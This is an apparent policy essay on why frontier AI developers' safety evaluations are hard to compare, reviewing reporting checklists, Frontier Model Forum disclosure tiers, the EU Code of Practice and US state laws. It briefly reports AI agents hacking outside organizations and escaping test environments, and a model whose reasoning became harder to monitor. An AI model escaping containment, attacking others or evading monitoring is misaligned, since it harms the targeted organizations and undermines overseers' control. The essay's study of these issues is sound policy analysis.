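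In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries included none of these settings, and the outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of them on average.

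Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so outsiders had few chances to compare results. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations.

These figures cover only the reports entered in a growing database, so some of the missing settings may exist in reports that nobody has entered. Some of the conflicts may also be false alarms. Two organizations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on another test, MMLU-Pro, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the scores may belong to different ones. The 5% rule also ignores sampling error.

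Even with those reservations, the database puts results from different organizations side by side and shows where they disagree, which a checklist for a single system card can't do. It works best for public benchmarks that many people run. For a private test such as OpenAI's Bio-Probe, it could only record the one score that the developer chose to publish.

### Advice from governments

Government bodies have issued guidance that overlaps with these proposals. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a draft on automated benchmarks, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes its purpose as encouraging voluntary adoption. (NIST is the standards agency that houses the center.)

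*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry and science department (ISED), covers both developers and outside testers. It proposes that they should at least state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest, for which STREAM has no criterion. ISED also wants almost every score to have a confidence interval.

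ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. A tester that finds a way around a model's safeguards would give the developer the full method but tell the public only in general terms what it had tried. ISED favors more consistency between reports, but warns that an overly rigid format could encourage companies to game it.

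Much of this work concerns benchmarks. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of safeguards, trials of how much a model helps people, assessments that need expert judgment, and the interpretation of results. The first version of STREAM wasn't designed for attempts to break safeguards or for trials with human participants, although it includes some preliminary advice on the trials. Either document would therefore give limited help to a customer who wants to know whose protections against bioterrorism work better. Audit Cards apply to every type of assessment but cover each method in less detail.

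### Complete reports of weak tests

A developer could earn full credit on nearly every STREAM criterion while reporting a bad test. For example, it could give a model a badly worded exam of 50 questions from an introductory biology textbook, describe the questions, graders and settings in full, and conclude from a low score that the model is harmless.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure the quality of reporting, and they say nobody should use it directly to judge whether a model is safe. Staufer and colleagues scored reports on the same principle, so an assessor who said that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would have received the top mark for review.

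People may mistake a completeness score for a safety rating. Ghosh and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a high score as evidence that its testing was rigorous. They avoid letter grades and pass marks for this reason, but admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

McCaslin and colleagues defend checklists by arguing that a complete report lets outsiders discover that a test is weak. For example, Reed and colleagues could question o3's virology score because OpenAI had disclosed which version of the test it used.

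I can't find a good answer to that defense, but it depends on someone having the expertise and time to read the details.

The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers, who are short of time and technical knowledge, tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. A hospital choosing between two products is unlikely to read them more closely. Someone would have to read the full reports on its behalf and explain which weaknesses matter.

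Even an expert can't use a checklist to find tests that a developer left out. Reed and colleagues scored each benchmark in a card, so a company that published only its reassuring results could still score very well. The company could also fill in every field with false figures. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars, as a warning about safety claims that outsiders can't scrutinize. Volkswagen could have falsified the extra figures on a more detailed form too, though they might have helped investigators check its claims.

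Filling in a checklist also takes time, which could leave less for testing. Staufer and colleagues worry about this for small organizations in particular. McCaslin and colleagues are more optimistic because they found, when writing their own examples, that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

### What happened in medicine

McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine as a field that has benefited from reporting standards. In 1996, researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomized trials, in which chance decides which treatment each patient gets. Many journals later endorsed it.

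One item on the list is allocation concealment, which means the person enrolling patients can't find out in advance which treatment the next patient will receive. Without it, a doctor might steer healthier patients toward the new drug, making it look better than it is. Readers who don't know whether the researchers concealed the allocation can't tell how far to trust the result.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) gathered 50 evaluations of CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials, for a Cochrane review, *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*. Authors adequately described allocation concealment in 45% of trials in journals that endorsed the checklist and 22% in journals that didn't. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, although only five of the differences were statistically significant.

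The checklist probably helped, but we can't tell from the review how much, because journals that endorsed CONSORT may already have had stricter editors, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. More than half of the trials in endorsing journals still lacked an adequate description of a basic safeguard against bias.

Journals' endorsement of CONSORT also failed to stop selective reporting. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT. On average, the trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without saying so. Goldacre's team sent 58 letters of correction, of which the journals published 23.

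The team could detect the changes because the researchers had recorded their planned outcomes before the trials ended. AI developers rarely do this. In Ghosh and colleagues' database, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark. Developers also publish their own system cards, and no editor can send back an incomplete one, so a voluntary checklist may well achieve less in AI than CONSORT did in medicine.

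Better reporting didn't make medical trials measure the same things, either. If a trial of one back treatment records pain after a week and a trial of another records how many patients are back at work after a year, readers can't tell which treatment is better, even if both trials are fully described. Medical researchers have addressed this separately by agreeing on "core outcome sets", short lists of results that every trial of a given condition should measure. The equivalent for AI would be a small set of biology tests that every frontier developer ran in addition to its own, with the scores reported according to STREAM or a similar standard.

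## Has the Frontier Model Forum produced a common format?

Frontier developers could agree on a core set of tests, or on a shared form for reporting them, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum has not published a form that its members must fill in. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, the newest dated 31 July 2026, on subjects from measuring training compute to securing AI agents. None of the titles mentions a reporting template. One brief, from March 2025, is about how to report test results, and the Forum calls its advice there "general rather than absolute".

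### Surveys of what members do

Some of the Forum's publications describe current practice without telling members which practice to choose. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts developers' methods into three types. A relative assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill, such as practical laboratory work, that experts consider a barrier to causing serious harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without.

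Suppose one member clears its model because it scores below an older model on biology benchmarks. Another clears its own because novices who used the model did no better in a simulation than novices who didn't. Both companies used a recognized method, but readers can't tell from the two results whose model is less dangerous. The Forum accepts this variety and says that any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid".

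The same report has useful advice on comparing models, including prompting them consistently, checking for leaked answers, and distinguishing a refusal from a lack of ability. These are many of the conditions two companies would have to match. But the Forum presents the report as a snapshot of practice and says developers may adapt the methods to their own situations.

When the Frontier Model Forum introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it wrote that harmonizing how companies carry out their safety frameworks would allow "meaningful comparisons between different organizations' assurances". It acknowledged that companies still differed significantly, and said it hoped the reports would support work on standards.

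### Who may see what

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, is closer to a reporting standard. It covers benchmarks, expert attempts to draw out harmful answers, and trials of how much a model helps people. The Forum sorts 18 kinds of information by who should see them, and marks eight whose audience may depend on the evaluation's result.

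| Who may see it | Usually the same whatever the result | May depend on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question; scientific field; broad methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Full threat models (detailed accounts of how an attack might happen); detailed results and their interpretation; elicitation techniques |
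| Only those responsible for the model or for guarding against its risks | Training data; private test datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

A company would normally name the model it tested, but not if the results revealed a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. Footnotes also let companies be vague about the branch of biology and the participants' backgrounds when the results are sensitive.

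Many of the Forum's experts wanted companies to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was too little consensus to recommend it, so the Forum reserves these techniques for sharing within trusted networks. It suggests a company could still publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or say in general terms that the model had tools.

That would not be enough for a like-for-like comparison. Two companies might run the same private biology test and report scores of 45% and 60%, each saying that it spent about 200 hours on elicitation and gave its model tools. Readers would know that both had made a serious effort, but not whether one had counted the best of ten attempts and the other a single attempt, which could account for the whole 15-point gap.

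The Forum wants companies to report their methods in full for public benchmarks, which would seem to include the prompts and the number of attempts. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that elicitation techniques should be kept out of public reports, which a company could cite if it preferred to disclose little.

The trusted networks, which include rival developers, could make comparisons that the public couldn't. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement ten days after it published the brief, but a progress update in February 2026 described the shared information as threats and vulnerabilities, which is narrower than test methods. The Forum also says there may be value in sharing private test datasets with other developers. If members ran one another's private tests in the same way, they would have a common protocol, but a hospital choosing between their products would benefit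 only if they published the scores.

### The case for secrecy

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. The Forum also warns of attention hazards, in which publicity leads people to consider a form of attack they might otherwise have overlooked. It worries that reports on biological testing could increase the risks the tests are meant to measure.

A company may pay experts for months to find the prompts, tools and extra training that get the most out of a model on a dangerous task. If it publishes these elicitation methods, an attacker gets, for free, a tested way to improve the model. A full threat model could be even more useful to an attacker, because it identifies which obstacles really stop people and which of them a model can remove. The attacker might otherwise have to learn this through slow and expensive failures.

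Publication is also irreversible, and the possible harm is enormous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing the details of one evaluation added a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that killed ten million people. The expected number of deaths would be 100. Nobody could measure so small a probability, but it would be hard to show that a more accurate comparison between two products saved as many lives.

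Making safety reports easier to compare can be dangerous. A hospital could use a comparison table to find the model least useful for making weapons, but an attacker could use the same table to find the most useful one. Facts that reveal little in one company's report may reveal more when readers can compare them with the same facts from five others in a common format. The Forum therefore advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models. It allows wider disclosure of a weakness after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't fix every copy.

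These are strong reasons to withhold working prompts, attack plans and unfixed weaknesses, but poor reasons to withhold most of what Reed and colleagues found missing from the 2025 system cards, such as confidence intervals and the scores of human experts. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had 322 questions or that the tester ran it ten times. Even the number of attempts, which is part of elicitation, hardly needs to be secret, since any attacker would think to try more than once.

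A public ranking poses some danger, but it is limited because developers already publish risk ratings and many benchmark scores, and an attacker can try several products. Ranking how well safeguards work would reveal more to attackers than ranking general biological knowledge, so it might be reasonable to give a regulator the full safeguard ranking and publish only the knowledge ranking.

### When disclosure depends on the result

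If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only a broad finding, such as the overall risk level. It also reports that some experts think companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense for each report on its own, because details of a test the model failed are less useful to attackers, and outsiders need them to check a reassuring claim.

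Across many reports, though, the policy would give readers the most detail about the least worrying models. Suppose 20 of every 100 models produce a worrying result, and developers withhold the details for 80% of those models and, for commercial reasons, for 20% of the others.

| | Details withheld | Details published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying result | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No worrying result | 16 | 64 | 80 |
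| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 68 models with published details, 4 (about 6%) had a worrying result, compared with half of the 32 without. Anyone who studied only the published details would badly underestimate the danger. A more careful reader would treat missing details as a warning, but that would be unfair to 16 of the 32 developers that withheld them. An attacker could draw the same inference and concentrate on those 32 models, which would partly defeat the purpose of withholding the details.

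Developers could avoid this by deciding before a test what they will withhold, and keeping to that decision whatever the result. They would sometimes withhold harmless details, but nobody could learn anything from the omission.

Broad risk ratings make the problem less serious. Readers know that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra High in biology, even if they can't see every result behind the rating. Companies sometimes withhold details even when the news is good. OpenAI withheld the details of its pandemic exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra, although the experts' verdict was reassuring. Some of the Forum's experts would have wanted more disclosure in this kind of case, because the verdict was a claim that a model lacked an ability.

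### Did members follow the advice?

An outsider can easily check two of the Forum's recommendations. A report on a benchmark should include one example question, with anything hazardous blacked out. If people took part in an evaluation, the report should also include their results.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all Forum members, published between April and June 2025, soon after the March brief, the three system cards that Reed and colleagues examined. None of the cards included an example question.

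Google's card also lacked a human baseline for its virology test, but this did not clearly depart from the Forum's advice. The Forum recommends a human baseline for methods that involve human participants, but Google's test was a multiple-choice benchmark run on its models.

The companies had some excuse for leaving out the example questions. The guidance was preliminary, they had little time to act on it, and the Forum elsewhere lists example tasks among the items whose inclusion may depend on the result. But the Forum had said that companies could black out the hazardous parts, as was later done in one of STREAM's examples.

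The Forum's advice allowed the cards' incomplete accounts of elicitation. It also called for a small extra disclosure, and there the companies fell short. They might have written the same cards if the Forum had published nothing.

OpenAI still reports human baselines, as in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. For its exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported the graders' estimate of how long the expert teams' work would have taken without the model. This is weaker evidence than measuring how people perform without it. Neither example shows whether the companies have started to publish sample questions.

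### Plans for a Standards Authority

Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with more authority. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted to base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

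Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly advised the president against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026).

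*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the plan in detail. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies provisionally call it, would support outside testing before release and set rules for how developers disclose safety and security incidents. It would also certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

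Some of this would make developers easier to compare. If every member had to report the same kinds of incident, readers could compare the numbers, though a company that looked harder for incidents would probably find more. Common qualifications for auditors would make one company's audit less likely to be much easier than another's. Standards for existing promises could help most, because an auditor could not check a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" until it had a more definite meaning. But the disclosure rules in 李's account concern incidents, and 李 does not include a common layout for system cards among the functions.

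The planners have not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members of the planning group doubt that the Center has the resources to keep up. If the Authority ran the same tests on all three founders' models and published the results, readers would have comparable results, which the Forum hasn't provided.

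The companies also have to decide whom the standards cover. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The standards might therefore help a customer compare Google with OpenAI, but not either of them with Meta. To decide fairly which models qualify, the Authority would need to measure all of them in the same way, so it might have to create a common protocol for general capability before it had one for safety.

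Competitors suspect that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Expensive audits could keep smaller companies out. The founders could reduce the suspicion by letting outsiders help write the standards and by scaling the requirements to what a model can do.

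A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also objected, telling The Information that a new organization might not solve the underlying problem. According to 李's summary, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding an institution. The Forum's record lends the objection some support, because three years after its launch it had published a good deal of advice, but its members still reported their tests in different ways.

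The comparison with FINRA also makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The Authority would have neither advantage, and Stan notes that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. A developer that disliked an auditor's findings might leave. In late September 2026 the Authority was still a plan, with no settled leadership or membership rules.

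### The UK institute's offer

The UK government's AI Security Institute has proposed another route to common practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it offered to work with developers on practices for managing risk, particularly the risks that now arise while a model is still in development. The institute hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is not trying to impose requirements.

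The institute has an advantage over an industry body. It has contributed to system cards from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and as a government agency it belongs to the trusted networks with which the Forum would share elicitation details. It could examine how two companies tested their models and say publicly whether the scores were comparable, without publishing any dangerous prompts.

But it would need the companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A developer that expected to do badly in a comparison could refuse to take part, and the institute might hesitate to publish findings for fear of losing access to the next model. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's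 *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of legal powers to access models, and of independent verification of safety claims, among the gaps the UK needs to address.

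## Do regulators' templates make reports comparable?

Unlike the UK, the European Union can force companies to show their models to its testers. Under the EU's AI Act, every company that provides a general-purpose AI model has to document it. Companies whose most advanced models pose "systemic risk", such as a serious threat to public health or security, must also assess and reduce that risk. They can show this by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025. But the Commission also uses the Code to judge what non-signatories do instead, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026).

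Signatories with systemic-risk models prepare two documents that are relevant to comparing developers' safety practices. The Model Documentation Form describes the model and how the company built it. In the EU Model Report, the company argues that the model is safe enough to release.

### The Model Documentation Form

The *Model Documentation Form* has more than 30 fields, from the model's name to the energy used in training. Many have units, tick boxes or a recommended length, such as 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. Crosses beside each field show which groups should receive the information: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities, or "downstream providers" (companies that build products on the model).

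| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Length of training | Days, and days of chip time | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
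| Intended uses | About 200 words | About 200 words | About 200 words |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | About 100 words |

In the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping this documentation up to date. The form has columns for downstream providers and the authorities, but none for the public. Signatories should give downstream providers the information meant for them without waiting for a request. The authorities receive their information only if the AI Office asks for it, and the Office may ask only for what it strictly needs.

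The AI Office can easily compare two companies' entries in a field such as the number of parameters, or weights. Downstream providers can compare much less because they see only a range. The top range covers everything above a trillion parameters, so a model with 1.1 trillion and one with 10 trillion would have the same entry.

Two companies may measure different things even when the form fixes a unit. Each company reports how much computation its finished model needs to do a task, in a standard unit and to two significant figures. But until the Commission adopts a measurement method, each company chooses the task. If one company reports the computation for generating 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another for 10,000, the second model will look about ten times as efficient even if the two are identical. Readers could correct for this because companies also have to describe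 the task, but the correction would be much harder if only one of the tasks involved reading long documents.

The form handles one kind of missing information well. A company that can't estimate its energy use may enter "N/A", but it should also say which facts it lacks, so readers can tell whether it doesn't have the figure or would rather not give it.

None of the fields covers safety test results, so a downstream provider could not tell from the forms which of two models gives more help with biological weapons.

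### The EU Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to report safety results in the EU Model Report. The report must cover the model's design and expected uses, the versions on sale, the behavior the company intends, the risks it found, its safeguards and their limits, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must also justify its decision to go ahead and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outsider tested the model, the company must explain why that was acceptable.

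Many of these requirements address gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 system cards. The company must state how it drew out the model's abilities, how it scored each test, and how the model compared with a human baseline, if there is one. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail.

Signatories must also give the AI Office at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples have to be random, so a company can't pick the most reassuring ones. But if one in ten of a model's answers on a test were dangerous, five random samples would include a dangerous answer only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With 30 samples, the figure would be 96%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to in order to reliably catch problems that occur in a small share of answers.

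A company must give the AI Office its report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, as long as it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months. It must update sooner if it has reason to think something has seriously undermined its safety argument.

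The public gets much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only "insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their protections if published.

A company doesn't have to publish even a summary if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the process. The conditions for this exemption show that a sound comparison takes far more information than someone has when comparing an Anthropic model with an OpenAI model from their system cards. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario. Its scores on relevant benchmarks can be no higher, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards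 that could materially increase the risk. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model. Under the Code, it is assumed to have this for its own models and for any others whose weights and other relevant details it can examine.

### Where companies set their own criteria

The Code fixes what signatories must cover more firmly than how they must measure it or what they must conclude.

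| Part of the EU Model Report | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must assess | Whether its model poses others |
| Tests | High scientific standards, and a full account of the methods | Which tests to run |
| Size of a risk | An estimate of both probability and severity | Whether to use words, a grid or numbers |
| Risk tiers | Measurable levels based on what the model can do, at least one of which it has not reached | Where each level lies |
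| Acceptable risk | A safety margin and a justification | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the margin should be |

The four compulsory risks are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is an improvement, because a signatory can't leave out any of these subjects entirely.

Companies have much more freedom in how they express the size of a risk. One could call the risk from biological weapons "moderate", another could call it "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and a third could estimate a 1–2% chance of €10 billion to €50 billion in damage. All three formats are acceptable, but only the third lets the AI Office calculate an expected loss, which would be between €100 million and €1 billion. A reader couldn't tell from these reports whether the three companies agree about the risk or differ by a factor of a hundred.

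Each company also decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines its own tiers, explains how it uses them, and justifies the result. The Code requires at least one tier to lie beyond the model's current abilities. GPT-6 Astra has already reached OpenAI's top level in cybersecurity, for example, so OpenAI needs a further tier to follow the Code. But a company could set that tier just above its latest model's abilities or far above them.

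The AI Office has tried to limit the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate protections. Two companies could still disagree about which circumstances are exceptional.

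Some questions about how a company organizes its safety work have clearer answers. Under the EU GPAI Code of Practice, a signatory is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Outsiders could compare two companies on that point by answering yes or no for each. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* provided a detailed checklist for this part of the Code in October 2026.

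### Since enforcement began

The AI Office had no power to enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect, until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office also enforces the more basic duties to document models and summarize their training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

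Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. If the Office asked each company the same questions, the answers may be easier to compare than the companies' own reports. But the answers go to the Office, so customers won't see them.

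By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Act doesn't cover them, some of the most revealing evidence about how carefully companies work could fall outside the EU's reporting system.

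The AI Office does not appear to have published a template for the EU Model Report, though the Commission has issued templates for other documents. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* contains the template companies must follow when they summarize their training data for the public. The template for serious incidents has set fields for the facts that the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

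GovAI was still asking for something similar in October 2026. It found that biological evaluations were hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differed. It recommended that companies use a standard format to report how much their models help people with biological tasks, and that they tie each capability threshold to a named response. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A common layout would be easier to agree on for capabilities than for safeguards. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

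The Office also has few people to compare reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. With 15 companies, the unit would have two or three people for each, and a company may release several models a year. Even if each company could still choose its own tests, a template would give staff more time to judge the reports, because they wouldn't have to search each one for the matching passages.

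### What the AI Office can compare and the public can't

The Code does more to meet the four conditions for a comparison at the AI Office than it does for everyone else.

| Condition | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Met for the four compulsory risks | Visible in outline |
| Measurement | Not met, but the Office can see how the tests differ and run its own | Not met, and often impossible to check |
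| Decision rule | Not met, but the Office can read each company's justification | Not met, and the justification may be missing |
| Access | Met, apart from cuts that national security laws require | Summaries, with removals |

To compare OpenAI's "High" with Anthropic's "CB-1", the AI Office can find out which questions each company asked, how many attempts it allowed and how it treated refusals. If both companies kept the individual answers, the Office could ask for them and score them under the same rule. It could also decide that one company's threshold was lower than the other's. The Office would have to do most of this itself, because the Code doesn't require the two companies to use the same test or threshold.

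A hospital choosing between the two products can't do any of that. The Office could publish its conclusions, but confidentiality rules limit what it can reveal from the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long system cards, so the hospital may not learn much more about either from the Code's public summaries. It would learn more about a company that has published almost nothing.

### A public list of judgment calls

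Martino Lena argues that even the AI Office lacks an important kind of evidence. Companies make many decisions that science can't settle, such as when to stop testing or what to count as harmful, and the Code doesn't require them to identify these as decisions. The Code requires companies to justify some choices, including how they set their risk tiers, but they largely decide what to justify and how thoroughly.

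Her first example is OpenAI's rule for scoring refusals. In her second, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. OpenAI also said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. More evaluators or better methods could measure that loss more accurately, but couldn't show how much is acceptable. In the third example, which is about access, Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but objects that public safety shouldn't depend on good faith.

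She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgments are unavoidable. Each company would say where on the list its decisions fall and which principles guided them. The Office could then see which companies make similar choices and ask the outliers why they differ, but it would not tell companies what to decide.

Based on the differences described so far, such a list might include questions about how the company scores refusals and which year's tools it uses as the baseline for a biological threshold. The answers would fit on a page and would keep readers from ranking companies by numbers that aren't comparable.

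The Office could also draft a first version of the list quickly. Martino Lena points out that all her examples come from public documents, so the Office wouldn't need to wait for companies to send anything. But companies might answer with stock phrases about balancing risks and benefits, and the list would miss any important choice that its writers hadn't thought of. The list would work best if most entries offered a few specific options, followed by space for an explanation.

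The AI Office could also standardize the tests themselves. It has already commissioned some that might be suitable. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to help develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a group led by the research organization FAR.AI. GovAI is also a member, so it has some stake in how the Office uses such tests. If the Office ran the same evaluations on every company's models under the same conditions, it could compare the scores directly, which it can't do with a list of judgment calls.

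Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are probably the wrong target because the technology changes too fast. Models can reach near-maximum scores on tests such as ExploitBench within months, which supports her view, since drafting a law or revising the Code takes longer. But the Office could leave the Code's duty to take a common test in place and replace the questions whenever they became too easy. It could also run a few older models on each new version so that scores could be compared across versions.

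Her point about value judgments is only a limited objection to fixed tests. The Office, too, would have to decide how to treat refusals, and some experts would disagree with its choice. But a comparison mainly requires the same rule for everyone, even if that rule may favor some models.

The list is better suited to questions about how much risk a company ought to accept, or whether it was right to release a model that is harder to monitor, because no test can settle them. For a straightforward question about ability, such as which model gives a novice more help with a known pathogen, the Office would learn more from a common test.

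### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework.

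The law specifies these headings but does not prescribe a layout, test or measure of risk. Developers can put the information in their ordinary system cards, and they choose the thresholds in their own frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Faster reports would help the state respond, but they don't make companies' tests more alike. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits would make companies' statements more credible, but if auditors check each developer against its own framework, a company with easy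 rules could pass while a stricter one failed. None of the three laws appears to set a common metric.

This flexibility is deliberate. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will affect how well this works. The safety chapter of the EU Code, whose drafting Ziosi helped lead, takes a similar approach but specifies the contents of a report in far more detail.

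More detail would make the frameworks easier to check, but not necessarily easier to compare. A state could do more to make them comparable by requiring companies to report the same few facts about each threshold, such as its baseline year, and letting them explain the rest at whatever length they thought useful. Regulators might pick the wrong facts to standardize, but they could change a short list more easily than a long set of rules.

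### The same questions for every company

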